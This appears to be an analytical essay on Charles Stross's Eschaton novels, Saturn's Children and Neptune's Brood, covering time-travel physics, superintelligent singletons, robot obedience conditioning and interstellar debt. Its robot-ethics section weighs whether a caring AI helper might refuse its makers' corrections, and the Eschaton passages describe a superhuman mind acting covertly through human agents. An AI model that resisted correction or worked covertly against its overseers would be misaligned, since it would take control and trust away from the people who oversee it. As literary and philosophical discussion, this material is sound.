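In the novels' twenty-first century, soon after the Earth's population passes ten billion, computers overtake human intelligence with the help of loops that send information into their own past. The Eschaton, named after the theological term for the end of the world, emerges almost at once. One day nine-tenths of the population vanishes. Governments collapse, and the engineers who set the internet's technical standards end up running what is left of the United Nations.

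About a century later, Earth's first faster-than-light ships begin to find the missing people. The Eschaton had sent them through wormholes, tunnels between distant points in space and time, to planets scattered over some 6,000 light-years. It left them cornucopia machines, which can build almost any object from raw atoms, and a monument on each world. In the inscription, the Eschaton says that it is not a god, that it descends from humans and exists in their future, and that they must obey one law: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

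A causality violation is an effect that comes before its cause, as when a message reaches the past. The light cone in the law is the region of space and time from which a signal no faster than light could have influenced the Eschaton's birth. For the "or else", Fourmilab mentions planets struck by objects moving at nearly the speed of light, and artificial supernovae that sterilize a whole stellar neighbourhood.

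The wormholes also carried people back in time, by one year for every light-year of distance. This didn't quite break the Eschaton's own law, because travelers arrived exactly on the edge of the light cone, where any message they sent home would arrive too late to warn anyone. Settlers bound for a star 1,000 light-years away arrived 1,000 years before they left, but a radio message sent on arrival would take 1,000 years to reach Earth, getting there on the day they disappeared.

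If the settlers' descendants built a faster-than-light ship after 900 years and crossed the distance in a few weeks, they would reach Earth about a century before the Eschaton existed. By scattering people this way, the Eschaton gave them time to build civilizations but also made it possible for some of them to prevent its creation.

### How a reply can arrive before the question

Any signal that travels faster than light can serve as a time machine, even without a wormhole. This is because under relativity, two observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and neither is more correct.

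Suppose a ship leaves the Earth at 80 percent of the speed of light, with both clocks set to zero. Observers on the ship and on the Earth each measure the other's clock running at 60 percent of the normal rate.

1. In year 10, the Earth sends the ship an instantaneous signal. By the Earth's reckoning, the ship is 8 light-years away and its clock reads 6, because 10 × 0.6 = 6.
2. The crew receive the signal when their clock reads 6. They reply at once, with a transmitter that is instantaneous by the ship's reckoning.
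3. By the ship's reckoning the Earth is the one that has been moving, so the Earth's clock is slow. When the ship's clock reads 6, the Earth's reads 6 × 0.6 = 3.6.
4. The reply reaches the Earth in year 3.6, which is 6.4 years before the Earth sent the question.

If the question contains share prices and the crew repeat them in their reply, somebody on Earth can get rich. If the reply is "Don't send anything in year 10" and the Earth obeys, there is a paradox. The signals don't have to be instantaneous. With a ship at this speed, the answer reaches Earth before the question was sent if the signals travel faster than twice the speed of light in both directions, and the minimum is lower for a faster ship.

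There is no paradox if both signals use the same definition of "now". A reply that is instantaneous by the Earth's reckoning arrives in year 10, just after the question. People in the novels can therefore travel faster than light as long as they don't combine journeys in the wrong way. Kara.Reviews' *Iron Sunrise* also draws this distinction. They can also talk instantly through "causal channels" made of entangled particles that someone has first delivered slower than light. (Real entangled particles cannot carry a message.) The law therefore forbids certain routes, which any ship with the right engine could take, so inspecting the engine doesn't show whether the captain plans to break the law.

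### Why the Eschaton polices its own past

At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review Singularity Sky Iron Sunrise by Charles Stross* (2026) describes the Eschaton as humanity's future reaching back to make sure that no one aborts it. Its reasoning goes like this:

1. The Eschaton exists because certain things happened on Earth in the twenty-first century.
2. Anyone with a faster-than-light ship could, in principle, reach a time before they happened.
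3. A visitor could then prevent the Eschaton's birth, on purpose or by accident.
4. If that happened, there would be no Eschaton to put it right.
5. The Eschaton must therefore stop every such voyage before it succeeds.

Leaving this to the colonies' good sense would be risky, because a single failure is enough. If each of 500 worlds had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making such a voyage in a given century, the chance that at least one did would be about 39 percent.

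The third step is the doubtful one. The physicist Igor Novikov and others have argued that a time traveller's actions would already be part of history. If they are right, anyone who tried to prevent the Eschaton's birth would fail. Alternatively, each visit to the past might start a new branch of history. The visitor would then create a branch without an Eschaton, but the original would still exist in its own. The law makes most sense if there is a single history that people can change.

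The Eschaton behaves as if they can, and in *Iron Sunrise* it may have evidence. It can talk to its past and future selves, but it loses contact with the future one. A reader on Goodreads complains that nobody is likely to ever find out why. The lost contact could mean that somebody is about to erase the Eschaton, or only that it has been cut off from its future self.

### What a time loop does for a computer

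The Eschaton would have a reason to ban time machines even if nobody could change the past. In "Time Travel and Computing" (1991), Hans Moravec described how a computer could use a time machine to get answers without doing most of the computation. Suppose the computer has to find a divisor of 91 other than 1 and 91.

1. The computer receives a number between 2 and 90 from its own future.
2. It divides 91 by that number.
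3. If the division is exact, it sends the same number back to step 1. If not, it sends back the next number up, starting again at 2 after 90.

If 10 arrived, the computer would send back 11, but then 11 should have arrived. Only 7 and 13 come out the same as they went in. If history has to be consistent, one of them must arrive, and the computer finds the answer with a single division. The same method would work on a number with hundreds of digits, where trying every candidate is hopeless.

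A prime number creates a paradox because every candidate fails, so no single message is consistent. In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that only the probabilities have to be consistent. For a prime, every candidate could be equally likely to arrive. Adding one to each leaves them all equally likely, which resolves the paradox.

In "Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent" (2009), Scott Aaronson and John Watrous used Deutsch's rule to work out exactly how much computing power a time loop would add. A computer with a time loop, whether quantum or ordinary, could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE and no others. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes finding the best move in the board game Othello on a board of any size.

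Their method sends a snapshot of the computer's memory back in time, with one extra bit for the answer. Each trip round the loop performs a single step of a long calculation. The last step writes the answer into the extra bit and returns the memory to its starting state. The only probability distribution that a trip leaves unchanged is spread evenly over every stage of the calculation, with the correct answer attached to each. After doing one step itself, the computer can therefore read the answer from whichever snapshot arrives.

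A calculation that uses 300 bits of memory can pass through as many as 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A Matrioshka brain is limited to about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, so even at one erasure per state, it would need more than 10²⁵ times the present age of the universe to go through them all. A time loop would only have to carry 301 bits to do the same calculation.

Anyone who built such a device could out-think a rival that had turned its solar system into computers. The Eschaton grew out of this technique, so its law also protects its monopoly on the most powerful computers the novels' physics allows.

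### Hawking's alternative

Stephen Hawking proposed in 1992 that the laws of physics themselves prevent time machines from forming, an idea he called the chronology protection conjecture. If a wormhole were about to become a time machine, even the faint fluctuations of empty space could pass through it, return to the moment they started, and add to themselves repeatedly until their energy destroyed the wormhole. Hawking joked that this "makes the universe safe for historians", and he cited the absence of tourists from the future as evidence for the conjecture.

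The conjecture is unproven. Bernard Kay, Marek Radzikowski and Robert Wald showed in 1997 that the equations Hawking used break down where the time machine would form, so a full answer needs a quantum theory of gravity.

If Hawking is right, people who try to build a time machine lose the machine and perhaps their lives. In Stross's novels the machine would work, so the Eschaton has to intervene beforehand, and its punishment can kill people on planets that had no part in the attempt. Larry Niven's earlier short story "Rotating Cylinders and the Possibility of Global Causality Violation" (1977) falls between the two. In it, a sun explodes before an empire can finish its time machine, as if the universe were protecting itself. Stross makes an agent responsible for the explosion, one that may have gentler options.

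### The New Republic's fleet

In *Singularity Sky*, the Eschaton's gentler option is to use an engineer. The New Republic, which keeps most of its people at a nineteenth-century level of technology, learns that the Festival has arrived at Rochard's World, a colony forty light-years from its capital. The navy plans to travel about four thousand years into the future and then loop back to reach the colony close to when the Festival arrived. HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (72)* (2020) points out that the expedition is bound to fail, and that its time travel would also provoke the Eschaton into retaliating against the New Republic.

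Rachel Mansour, a UN agent from Earth, wants to prevent this because the punishment could force many other worlds to evacuate. She recruits Martin Springfield, who is upgrading the fleet's drives, to watch for signs of the plan. She doesn't know that he has worked for ten years for Herman, who is part of the Eschaton. Martin introduces a sixteen-microsecond error into the drive software so that the fleet arrives a little late, which should lead the admirals to conclude that the manoeuvre is useless.

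The Eschaton can blow up a star, so it could surely stop some warships itself. Stross has to give it a reason to employ Martin, and secrecy is a good one. If the Eschaton destroyed the fleet, everyone would learn that the route worked well enough to frighten it, whereas a fleet that turns up late discourages imitators. The job also requires access to the engines, and a foreign contractor is easier to place than a robot in a state that distrusts advanced machines. A small error that delays the fleet also spares bystanders, if the Eschaton cares about them.

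Rachel helps the Eschaton without working for it. Because its punishments fall on whole regions, every world has a reason to watch its neighbours, and the UN pays for inspectors who enforce the Eschaton's law. This spares the Eschaton some of the work of enforcement, but people may die if an inspector misses something.

### The Festival

The Festival is powerful but, unlike the Eschaton, imposes no law. It is a travelling civilization of uploads that builds what it needs from local material when it reaches a new system. It exists to repair gaps in the galaxy's flow of information. At Rochard's World it drops mobile phones from orbit and offers people anything they ask for in return for something it hasn't heard before. Burya Rubenstein, an exiled revolutionary, trades a political tract on what a sudden singularity would do to a repressive state for a cornucopia machine.

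According to Strange Horizons, this is dangerous to the New Republic because its rulers stay in power by controlling the material goods that people need. Once anyone can make those goods, the old order collapses within days. Rubenstein's revolution then collapses too, because people with unlimited wealth don't need his new government either. When the fleet attacks, the Festival's automatic defences eat it.

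The Festival brings down a state that the Eschaton had left alone, though it never sets out to conquer anybody. Stross said in Lebkowsky's discussion that the machines it gave away brought temporary wealth along with "a lot of headaches and atrocities", and that most people eventually went back to what they knew because the new devices were unreliable and could kill anyone who didn't understand them.

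### The ReMastered

In *Iron Sunrise* the threat to the Eschaton is deliberate. The star of Moscow, a prosperous, unremarkable planet, explodes, although stars of its type don't explode by themselves. Moscow's automatic deterrent then launches a counterattack against New Dresden, the planet's trade rival, with 800 million people. The weapons travel slower than light and will take thirty-five years to arrive. According to Publishers Weekly, the UN knows that somebody has framed New Dresden.

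Any two of Moscow's surviving ambassadors can call off the attack by sending their codes, but somebody is murdering the ambassadors. If fewer than two remain, nobody can stop the attack. Rachel and Martin try to protect them. The other main character is a teenager who calls herself Wednesday. Since childhood she has known Herman as an invisible friend who speaks through her implants. He gives her advice and occasionally asks for favours, one of which makes her a target and leads to the murder of her family.

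The trail leads to the ReMastered, a totalitarian movement. The blogger elfs (2007) explains in *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross* that they intend to build an "unborn god" from uploaded minds as a rival to the Eschaton. Fourmilab compares their belief to the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point, a prediction that intelligence at the end of the universe will become godlike and bring back the dead.

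The Eschaton's law bans causality violations but not building a second superhuman mind, though such a mind might be the greatest danger to the Eschaton. The Eschaton opposes the ReMastered anyway, through Herman. It therefore has interests beyond the law it carved on the monuments, and a planet that fully obeys that law can't be sure of being left alone.

### Is the Eschaton a singleton?

The refugees of *Accelerando* lack a singleton, Bostrom's idea of an agent without rivals. In "What is a Singleton?" (2006), he gave it two powers. It can prevent internal or external threats to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be an AI, but it could also be a democratic or tyrannical world government.

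In *Singularity Sky* the Eschaton fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton well. No human state can resist it, and it allocated territory when it assigned nine billion people to new planets. It levies no taxes and rarely interferes in politics, but the definition depends on what an agent can do. A singleton may leave most questions to others, as the Eschaton does when it lets the New Republic keep its aristocracy and secret police.

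*Iron Sunrise* makes it less certain that the Eschaton is a singleton. The Eschaton fails to save Moscow, has to rely on a teenager to run errands, and loses touch with its own future. Herman says another superhuman mind may be working through the ReMastered. If so, there are two agencies at the highest level and the Eschaton isn't a singleton, although it may have been one until recently. It could also be a singleton that makes mistakes, since Bostrom's definition requires enough power to keep control but not perfect knowledge.

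### Whether its rule is good for humans

The law itself benefits nearly everyone. If people can overwrite history, a single time traveller could erase the Eschaton and everybody born since. Humans would want somebody to prevent that, and hundreds of worlds that don't trust each other would find it hard to do themselves. A single ruler with a published rule is much easier to live with than the many competing minds of *Accelerando*, none of which can restrain itself without losing to the others.

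People have less reason to be grateful for how the Eschaton came to power and how it punishes. It moved nine billion people without asking them. Its penalties kill the innocent along with the guilty, and according to Fourmilab, it feels no more remorse than a baker does about yeast. It also leaves alone whatever doesn't threaten it, including the oppression in the New Republic. The serfs there have little freedom, so it is hard to defend this restraint as respect for human freedom.

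Self-interest doesn't explain why the Eschaton let humans live. It needs only the people who lived before its birth, because without them it would never have existed. Those who came later are the only people likely to build a time machine and use it against the Eschaton. Killing everyone on the day it was born would have effectively enforced its ban on time travel. Instead, it found them habitable planets and gave them machines to meet their needs.

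The Eschaton must therefore have had some other motive for sparing humans, which could be affection, curiosity, or an undisclosed use for them. The evidence favours some goodwill, but people cannot check it or hold the Eschaton to it, and it might not last if keeping them alive became a burden. That makes the Eschaton's rule tolerable, and probably better than having no ruler in a universe where time machines work, but humans would need to know why it spared them before they could call its rule good.

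### Why Stross invented the Eschaton and why he stopped

In Lebkowsky's 2003 discussion, Stross gave two storytelling reasons for the Eschaton. It let him work around the singularity, and it let his ships travel faster than light without the causality violations that he said general relativity forbids.

The second reason needs a small correction, because general relativity does not by itself require causes to come before effects. In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution to Einstein's equations, a rotating universe, in which a traveller could return to their own past. Physicists who rule this out, as Hawking did, are adding an assumption to the theory. Stross needed a rule from outside the theory too, and he had a character, the Eschaton, enforce it.

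In September 2010 Stross wrote on his blog that mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the setting "broken" and that he would write no more novels in it. He discussed this again in 2013 in notes titled "Crib Sheet: Iron Sunrise". *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), a short entry on a reader's blog, paraphrases him as saying he had painted himself into a corner. *Birthday Review* (2019) suggests that he also found the setting a bit worn out, though its reviewer thought there were more stories in it.

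The plot of *Iron Sunrise* suggests how Stross may have written himself into a corner. The Eschaton is difficult to surprise because it receives messages from its own future, so Stross cuts the connection to create suspense. This requires an enemy strong enough to cut it, and a war between two such minds would leave Rachel and Martin with little to do. Stross had invented the Eschaton to keep superhuman minds out of the way of his human characters, and a third book about the unborn god would have brought those minds back.

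The sequel Stross described in 2010 would have avoided that war. He planned to call it *Space Pirates of KPMG*, after the accounting firm, and to set it ten years after *Singularity Sky*, when the New Republic's economy has collapsed and its unpaid sailors have turned to robbing ships. They annoy the established pirates, who prefer to audit a cargo quietly and profit by trading on the information. Stross never wrote the book, but *Neptune's Brood* also has pirates with an interest in accounting.

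## Robots after human extinction in Saturn's Children

When *Saturn's Children* opens, humans have been extinct for two hundred years, and the robots they built as servants have settled the solar system from Mercury to Eris, beyond Pluto. The robots never fought their makers and went on working after the last one died. Stross told Locus that while planning the book he was also writing a blog post on why people are unlikely to colonize space, and he concluded that people themselves were the obstacle. Robots need no oxygen and can tolerate journeys that last years. Some have limbs amputated to save weight, as Cory Doctorow noted on Boing Boing (2008), and others travel on top of a radioactive reactor.

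The narrator, the sex robot Freya Nakamichi-47, is one of many copies of an original called Rhea. She calls the human species her One True Love but has never met a human. In Orbit's *An Extract from Saturn's Children*, she dates her second and "more definite" birth to 61 years after the extinction. She left the factory one year after the extinction, so she presumably spent about sixty years switched off. In the first scene she offends an aristo, one of the robots who own other robots. She takes a job as a courier to get off Venus.

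### How the robots learned to obey

In this future nobody ever manages to write an artificial mind from scratch. According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of Saturn's Children*, engineers cheat by training AIs from models of human brains. The details scattered through the novel add up to a procedure:

1. Copy the structure of a human brain into a robot.
2. Raise the robot in real time, as one would a child, and teach it the skills its work will require.
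3. Kill any trainee that shows too much independence.
4. Copy a successful trainee, called a template, onto "soul chips" and install them in as many bodies as the market wants.

Köseoğlu's *A Posthumanist Reading of Saturn's Children by Charles Stross* quotes Freya as saying that, as a result of this training, merely imagining that she might disobey one of her Creators can bring on "physically disturbing symptoms". Because of the fourth step, a copy made sixty years after the last human died has the same reflexes as one made before, and nobody has to keep reinforcing them.

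Some robots also had training in empathy. Köseoğlu explains that these robots cannot bring themselves to own slaves. Once the humans were gone, only robots who didn't care what happened to their slaves could take over as masters.

### How property can come to own itself

Human law also survived, and under it a robot is property. But a company is a legal person and can own a robot. Doctorow describes how the robots without empathy formed shell companies to buy their bodies from dead and absent owners. A robot that controls the company that owns it is free in practice, although it is still legally property.

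Lawyers have found a similar gap in real company law. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) credits Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that anyone can give a computer algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company.

The aristos then acquired the other robots and fitted them with slave controllers, chips that make the wearer carry out an owner's orders even when the owner is away. One character estimates that only a tenth of robots still own themselves. Freya is one of them, but her position is precarious. Rhea's rule that her copies must never leave one of their own in bondage has cost the family a great deal. Freya needs at least 200 Reals for the cheapest passage from Venus to the Moon and expects to spend another six years saving for it, so she saves at most about 33 Reals a year. A berth to Eris costs tens of thousands, which would take her more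 than three centuries at that rate. She considers indenturing herself to get away, and robots who cannot pay their way do sell themselves.

In *Response, Part 2*, a reply to essays on his work, Stross (2009) wrote that the setting "might appear at first sight to be a libertarian utopia", with the right kind of libertarians built to live in it. It has contracts, companies and secure property, but most of the population is enslaved.

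The economist Brad DeLong (2009) compares the aristos' trick with American history in one of those essays, *I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…*. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment was meant to protect former slaves from their former masters, but judges then held that companies were "persons" with rights under it. In the novel, DeLong suggests, robots need not obey other robots but must obey "persons", which include companies that other robots own. Stross answered that he hadn't known about the amendment and would have worked the irony harder if he had, so he did not plan the parallel. It fits the book's law better than its robots' psychology, because the aristos would hardly need slave controllers if a company's orders set off the same reflex as a human's.

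### The argument against built-in obedience

The novel's case against making servants this way can be put in five steps:

1. A robot that can do a servant's work without constant supervision needs a mind much like a human's.
2. Anything with such a mind is a person.
3. To condition a person so that they cannot refuse an order is to make them a slave.
4. The conditioning and the controls go on working for whoever holds them next.
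5. People who build obedient servants therefore create slaves, and leave strangers the means to command them.

The first premise is true in the novel because copying brains is the only method that ever worked. On SciFiWright, the novelist John C. Wright argues more generally that it is a logical paradox for a creature to be manlike enough to obey creatively yet have no power to think or will. He has a point about vague orders, since a servant told to make a guest comfortable has to work out what the guest would like. But the judgement needed to choose the means may not require the servant to have aims or feelings of its own. Language models already interpret vague orders, and nobody knows whether they are persons. Outside the novel, then, the first two premises need separate evidence, as they did for the uploaded lobsters.

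Stross gives the most support to the fourth premise. An aristo named Granita fits Freya with a slave controller, renames her Katherine Sorico, and orders her to obey "with enthusiasm", as if Granita were Rhea. The chip works whether or not Granita deserves obedience. Freya eventually defies a direct order and pulls her chips out, so the controllers can fail. The older conditioning is harder to escape because it is part of the mind that the engineers copied and can't be removed like a chip.

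### Asimov's Laws and Heinlein's *Friday*

*Saturn's Children* sets out Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics before the story begins. The laws first appeared together in his story "Runaround" (1942), as EPFL's *Three Laws of Robotics* recounts. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

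Once humans are extinct, the first two of Asimov's three laws of robotics have nothing to apply to, and only the third remains, which requires a robot to protect itself. None of the three protects one robot from another, so read literally, they allow everything the aristos do to other robots.

Schneier on Security's *A Robotic Bill of Rights* calls the Laws "a security device, protecting humans from robots", and relays some amendments proposed by the blogger Greg London. The first would make a robot act in its owner's best interests, which would benefit Granita. Rad Geek People's Daily's *Robot in Czech, Část Druhá* (2015) admires the Laws as a device that let Asimov write something other than another killer-robot story, but holds that anyone who really imposed them would be a slavemaster and deserve to be killed by the machines. Stross's robots could not kill their makers, and they treat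 their makers' beliefs as theology, with Darwin as a prophet.

The book's other model is Robert Heinlein's *Friday* (1982), whose heroine is also an artificial woman and a courier. Stross's publisher had asked for a saleable space opera as the second book of a contract. Stross said he chose late Heinlein because everybody imitates early Heinlein sooner or later. According to MacLeod (2009), in *Thank God it's Friday*, the main difference between the two women is that Friday is human but hardly anyone will recognize it, so she needs a place where she can belong, while Freya is in love with a species that no longer exists.

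Friday's trouble comes from other people's prejudice and would end if they changed their minds. But Freya would be unable to refuse the first human she met, even if her society granted her every right.

### The recreated human

The danger that drives the plot is a meeting between a robot and a living human. Several groups want to bring humans back, and the robots both long for this and dread it. The authorities' great fear is "pink goo", their name for self-replicating organic material. SelfAwarePatterns' *After human extinction a robot civilization* (2014) explains that Freya would have no choice but to fall in love with a real human if she met one. So, as Ben Jeapes' *Saturn’s Children, by Charles Stross* points out, anyone who got hold of a human and could control them would have enormous power.

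The second condition is harder to meet than the first. A robot that must obey humans would struggle to keep one prisoner, because the prisoner could simply order it to let them go. The conspirators would have to raise the human from infancy to give the right orders, or make sure the human never learned that robots must obey. Either seems possible. The Laws forbid harming a human, but a cunning robot might persuade itself that keeping one comfortable, ignorant and under its control does no harm.

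A single living human would also have more power than any human had before. When there were billions of humans, their orders could conflict, and courts and owners decided whose counted. With only one alive, nobody could countermand that person's orders, so the robots' reflex to obey would concentrate authority in that person, or in whoever influenced them.

Doctorow notes that a new human might instead liberate the robots, though it is not obvious how. The human could order every robot never to obey a human again, but the next human could cancel that order unless the robots had removed their conditioning in the meantime. The order alone would only suspend their slavery. The plot therefore supports the fourth premise well, at least for obedience owed to anyone in a certain category, regardless of what that master wants.

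### Whether a wish to help can be a mind's own

Freya says, with some bitterness, that the Creators made their intelligent servants "to love and fear them" because anything else would have been unethical. She is being sarcastic, but there is a serious argument for this view. A servant who hates every order is plainly wronged, but one who wants to help may be doing what it likes best. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) that it could be permissible to build robots that want to do people's chores. Nobody chooses the desires they start out with, so a robot designed to enjoy laundry isn't obviously worse off than a person who enjoys company because of evolution.

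If that is right, the third premise is too broad. Shaping what a mind wants need not enslave it if the desire becomes the mind's own, but it is hard to say when that has happened. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that the test is whether someone wants to be moved by the desire that moves them. Granita's order shows how a thorough designer could get around this test by installing enthusiasm along with obedience.

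A more revealing test is what happens when the mind thinks about refusing. A nurse who loves the work can imagine resigning without feeling ill, and would not help a patient to poison a relative. Freya can't imagine refusing without feeling ill, and her makers intended her to help even with something like the poisoning. She would also feel the same way about any human. According to Ben Jeapes, when love does come to her in the story, it surprises her and she decides it is worth fighting for. That sounds much more like a wish of her own. Even then she can't be certain, because for most of the book she wears the soul chip of her sister Juliette and is gradually turning into her.

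A helper like the nurse would also be safer in the wrong hands. If it cares how people's lives go, it has a reason to refuse a thief who has stolen the controls, while a conditioned robot has none. But such a helper could also refuse its makers, including when they want to correct a mistake in its training. The humans in the novel would not take that risk, so they killed every template that showed signs of being able to refuse.

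### How the humans' place became empty

The robots of *Saturn's Children* own nothing until their human owners are dead, unlike the Vile Offspring of *Accelerando*, who take matter and sunlight from living people. The robots could not bear to disobey their owners and are not much cleverer than them. Stross describes them as emulations of human consciousness in a universe where a singularity is impossible. After humans die out, the robots compete with each other for property, and they continue to do so in the sequel through interstellar trade.

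Nobody in *Saturn's Children* is sure why humans died out. SelfAwarePatterns takes the book's hints to mean that people with servants for every task retreated into private pleasures and lost interest in having children. MacLeod calls the robots humanity's "final and perhaps fatal" achievement. On this reading, humans died out because their machines looked after them too well, whereas the humans of *Accelerando* lose out because the new economy has no use for them.

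The dates make a gentle decline hard to believe. Freya calls robots "barely four centuries old at best", so they and humans overlapped for two centuries at most. For ten billion people to die out in that time, each generation would have to be about a thirtieth the size of the one before, or roughly one child for every fifteen women. At South Korea's 2023 birth rate of 0.72 children per woman, extinction would take about 650 years. Everyone would also have to lose interest in sex, because a single community that kept having children would eventually refill the planet. Something else must have killed off any such community. One hint of this is that nearly all other complex life on Earth has died too, which humans' loss of interest in sex would not explain.

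If people did stop having children, Asimov's First Law would not have helped, since it protects humans who exist and nobody is injured by never being born. Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. Rad Geek People's Daily considers this law even worse than the other three, because it lets robots hurt individuals for the good of the whole. Robots under that law might have saved the species in *Saturn's Children*, though perhaps only by forcing people to have children.

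## Debt between the stars in Neptune's Brood

*Neptune's Brood* is set around AD 7000, by which time robots have brought the human species back three times. "Humanity" now means the robots' descendants, who have bodies of artificial cells and store their minds on soul chips. They call biological humans the Fragile. According to the publisher's blurb, the species is extinct for the fourth time, but in *Neptune's Brood (Excerpt)* (Stross, 2013) a travel agent mentions that some still live at a place called Hector. A Church of the Fragile believes that humans must spread to the stars, so it carries others there, and many of them die.

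The characters in *Neptune's Brood* are descended from the robots of *Saturn's Children*, who were property; they own themselves but start life in debt. The narrator, Krina Alizond-114, is a historian of accountancy and a modified copy of a very rich banker, Sondra Alizond-1. Krina spent decades working off the price of making her, a "debt of instantiation" that Strange Horizons describes as an interest-bearing legal debt. New colonies also start in debt.

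### Who pays for a colony

Stross had long asked advocates of space colonization who would pay for it. In notes from 2014, which P2P Foundation's *Neptune's Brood* reprints, he put the cost of one starship at roughly a solar system's annual output, or about $50 trillion in present-day terms. He called that five or six times the annual output of the United States, but it was closer to three. He thought that without an economic reason to build such ships, the only plausible motive left was religious fanaticism, and that fanatics make dull characters.

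The ships cruise at 1 percent of the speed of light, so even Alpha Centauri is more than four centuries away, and no cargo is worth sending home. But a laser can carry designs, and even the minds of travellers, who wake up in new bodies at the other end. A starship therefore needs only a skeleton crew to build a laser beacon. The colony then buys everything else it needs to know from its neighbours. The neighbours won't run an expensive laser for nothing, though, and a new colony has nothing to sell. Messages between seller and buyer also take years, even at the speed of light.

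### Fast, medium and slow money

Fast money is ordinary cash. Its value depends on the local economy, so it is useless in another star system. Medium money measures the value of things that last for decades or centuries but are hard to spend, such as houses and space elevators. Star systems pay each other in slow money, a digital currency backed by the debts that new colonies take on.

Krina reaches the Dojima system with 7.02 slow dollars and 208.91 medium dollars. According to the travel agent, a tenth of a slow cent would pay for a month in a palace, so her slow dollars would last 585 years. She works as a ship's hand instead, partly to avoid being robbed. When she exchanges a couple of slow cents for cash, she loses 92 percent of their official value. Getting the full amount from the issuing bank would take nearly a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

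### How a payment crosses ten light-years

A digital coin is only data, so a dishonest owner could send the same coin to two star systems in opposite directions. Decades might pass before either found out about the other. Slow money therefore needs a trusted third party, an idea Stross took from DigiCash, the cryptographer David Chaum's electronic money. Suppose bank A is paying bank B, bank C is the notary, and the three are in different star systems, each ten light-years from the other two. One sequence that fits Stross's description is:

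1. In year 0 the owner signs the coin over to B, and A transmits it by laser.
2. In year 10 B receives the coin but can't spend it yet. B forwards it to C.
3. In year 20 C checks that nobody has already spent the coin, adds its own signature and sends it back.
4. In year 30 B receives the signed coin and can spend it.

The payment has taken thirty years to cross ten light-years, an average of a third of the speed of light. At that speed, Krina's wait of a billion seconds, or about 32 years, would correspond to a distance of about ten and a half light-years.

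Stross describes the maximum speed as a third of light speed, but in this sequence it depends on where the notary is. The payment would settle in 12 years if C were one light-year from B, and in 110 if C were 50 light-years away. Traders who wanted to settle quickly would prefer a notary close to B, though A might worry that the two were colluding. Wherever C is, B knows which star to signal, and an impostor would have trouble replying from there.

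Characters call these coins bitcoins, a name Stross borrowed in 2011 because a few readers might recognize it. A Goodreads reviewer objects that Stross missed the point of Bitcoin, which has no trusted notary. Instead, thousands of computers maintain a shared record and update it about every ten minutes. Between stars, the updates would have to be years or decades apart to give everyone time to receive them, so a notary seems a reasonable choice.

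### Passing the debt on

Economic Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles. Neptune's Brood* (2016) quotes a passage in which Krina explains that every colony goes deep into debt in its first decades because it has to buy skills its founders didn't know they would need. A colony may take centuries to build enough schools and laboratories to sell more knowledge than it buys. The easiest way out of debt is to found more colonies, because they will owe money to the colony that launched them.

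Suppose a colony starts out owing 10 million slow dollars. It borrows another 6.5 million for each of three starships, which brings its debt to 29.5 million. Each of the three new colonies owes the first one 10 million, so the first colony can clear its debt by signing those claims over to its creditors, and have half a million left. Stross compares this to the way banks create new money by lending. The three new colonies now owe 30 million between them, and each has to find three more stars.

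This resembles a pyramid scheme, in which early members get their money from later ones and the scheme fails when recruits run out. Stars could run out quite soon, even in a galaxy with so many, because the number of colonies triples in each generation while the number of stars within reach grows only with the cube of the distance. The table assumes that a generation lasts 1,000 years, that the frontier moves outward at 1 percent of the speed of light, and that stars are as common everywhere as near the Sun.

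| Years since the first launch | Settled systems the scheme needs | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 364 | 2,100 |
| 6,000 | 1,093 | 3,600 |
| 7,000 | 3,280 | 5,700 |
| 8,000 | 9,841 | 8,600 |

The novel is set about 5,000 years into the expansion, when hundreds of systems have been settled, so on these assumptions the scheme has less than 3,000 years left. A different number of daughter colonies would change the date, but any scheme that multiplies the colonies by a fixed number in each generation eventually runs out of stars.

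A commenter on the economist Robin Hanson's blog objects to calling this a Ponzi scheme, because the new worlds do exist. If slow money collapsed, their inhabitants would have to reorganize their economies, but they would still have their planets and factories. That matters to the people who live there, but it doesn't help a creditor thirty light-years away, who can't use the factories and wants a payment that can be sent by laser.

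### The Atlantis fraud

Krina specializes in a swindle called the FTL scam, after "faster than light". Steffen's *Hugo Novel Review (Part 2)* explains that nobody has invented a faster-than-light drive, but nobody has proved it impossible either, so people occasionally claim to have invented one and collect money from investors. Boing Boing's *Stross's Neptune's Brood* (2013) adds that such a drive would destroy the existing economy. A swindler could therefore also profit from the rumour alone, by buying slow dollars from frightened owners. At the 92 percent discount Krina accepted, the swindler could get back twelve and a half times the purchase price once the rumour proved false.

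Distance protects swindlers because an investor ten light-years away needs twenty years to ask a question and get an answer, and an inspector travelling by starship would take a thousand years to arrive.

The largest of these frauds took place two thousand years before the story. According to Kirkus Reviews, its organizers claimed to be founding a scientific colony to develop a faster-than-light drive. The colony, Atlantis, went silent, and two expeditions sent to investigate vanished. Its debts still exist, as does an uncompleted slow-money transfer called the Atlantis Carnet. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Neptune's Brood by Charles Stross* explains that the fraud made Sondra's fortune by exploiting a flaw in how colonies raise money. Krina's sister Ana has found one half of the Carnet, and Krina carries the other half, stolen from Sondra's bank. Together the halves would unlock part of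 the proceeds, so Sondra sends an assassin after her daughters.

The slow-money system makes this plot possible. A currency designed to outlast civilizations has to honour very old transactions, whereas a cheque becomes worthless after a few months. The system therefore preserves the evidence of a very old crime and a reason to kill for it. Reactor's *A review of Charles Stross’ Neptune’s Brood* reveals that the Atlantis project was not entirely a scam, since it produced something almost as useful as faster-than-light travel.

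### Krugman's theory of interstellar trade

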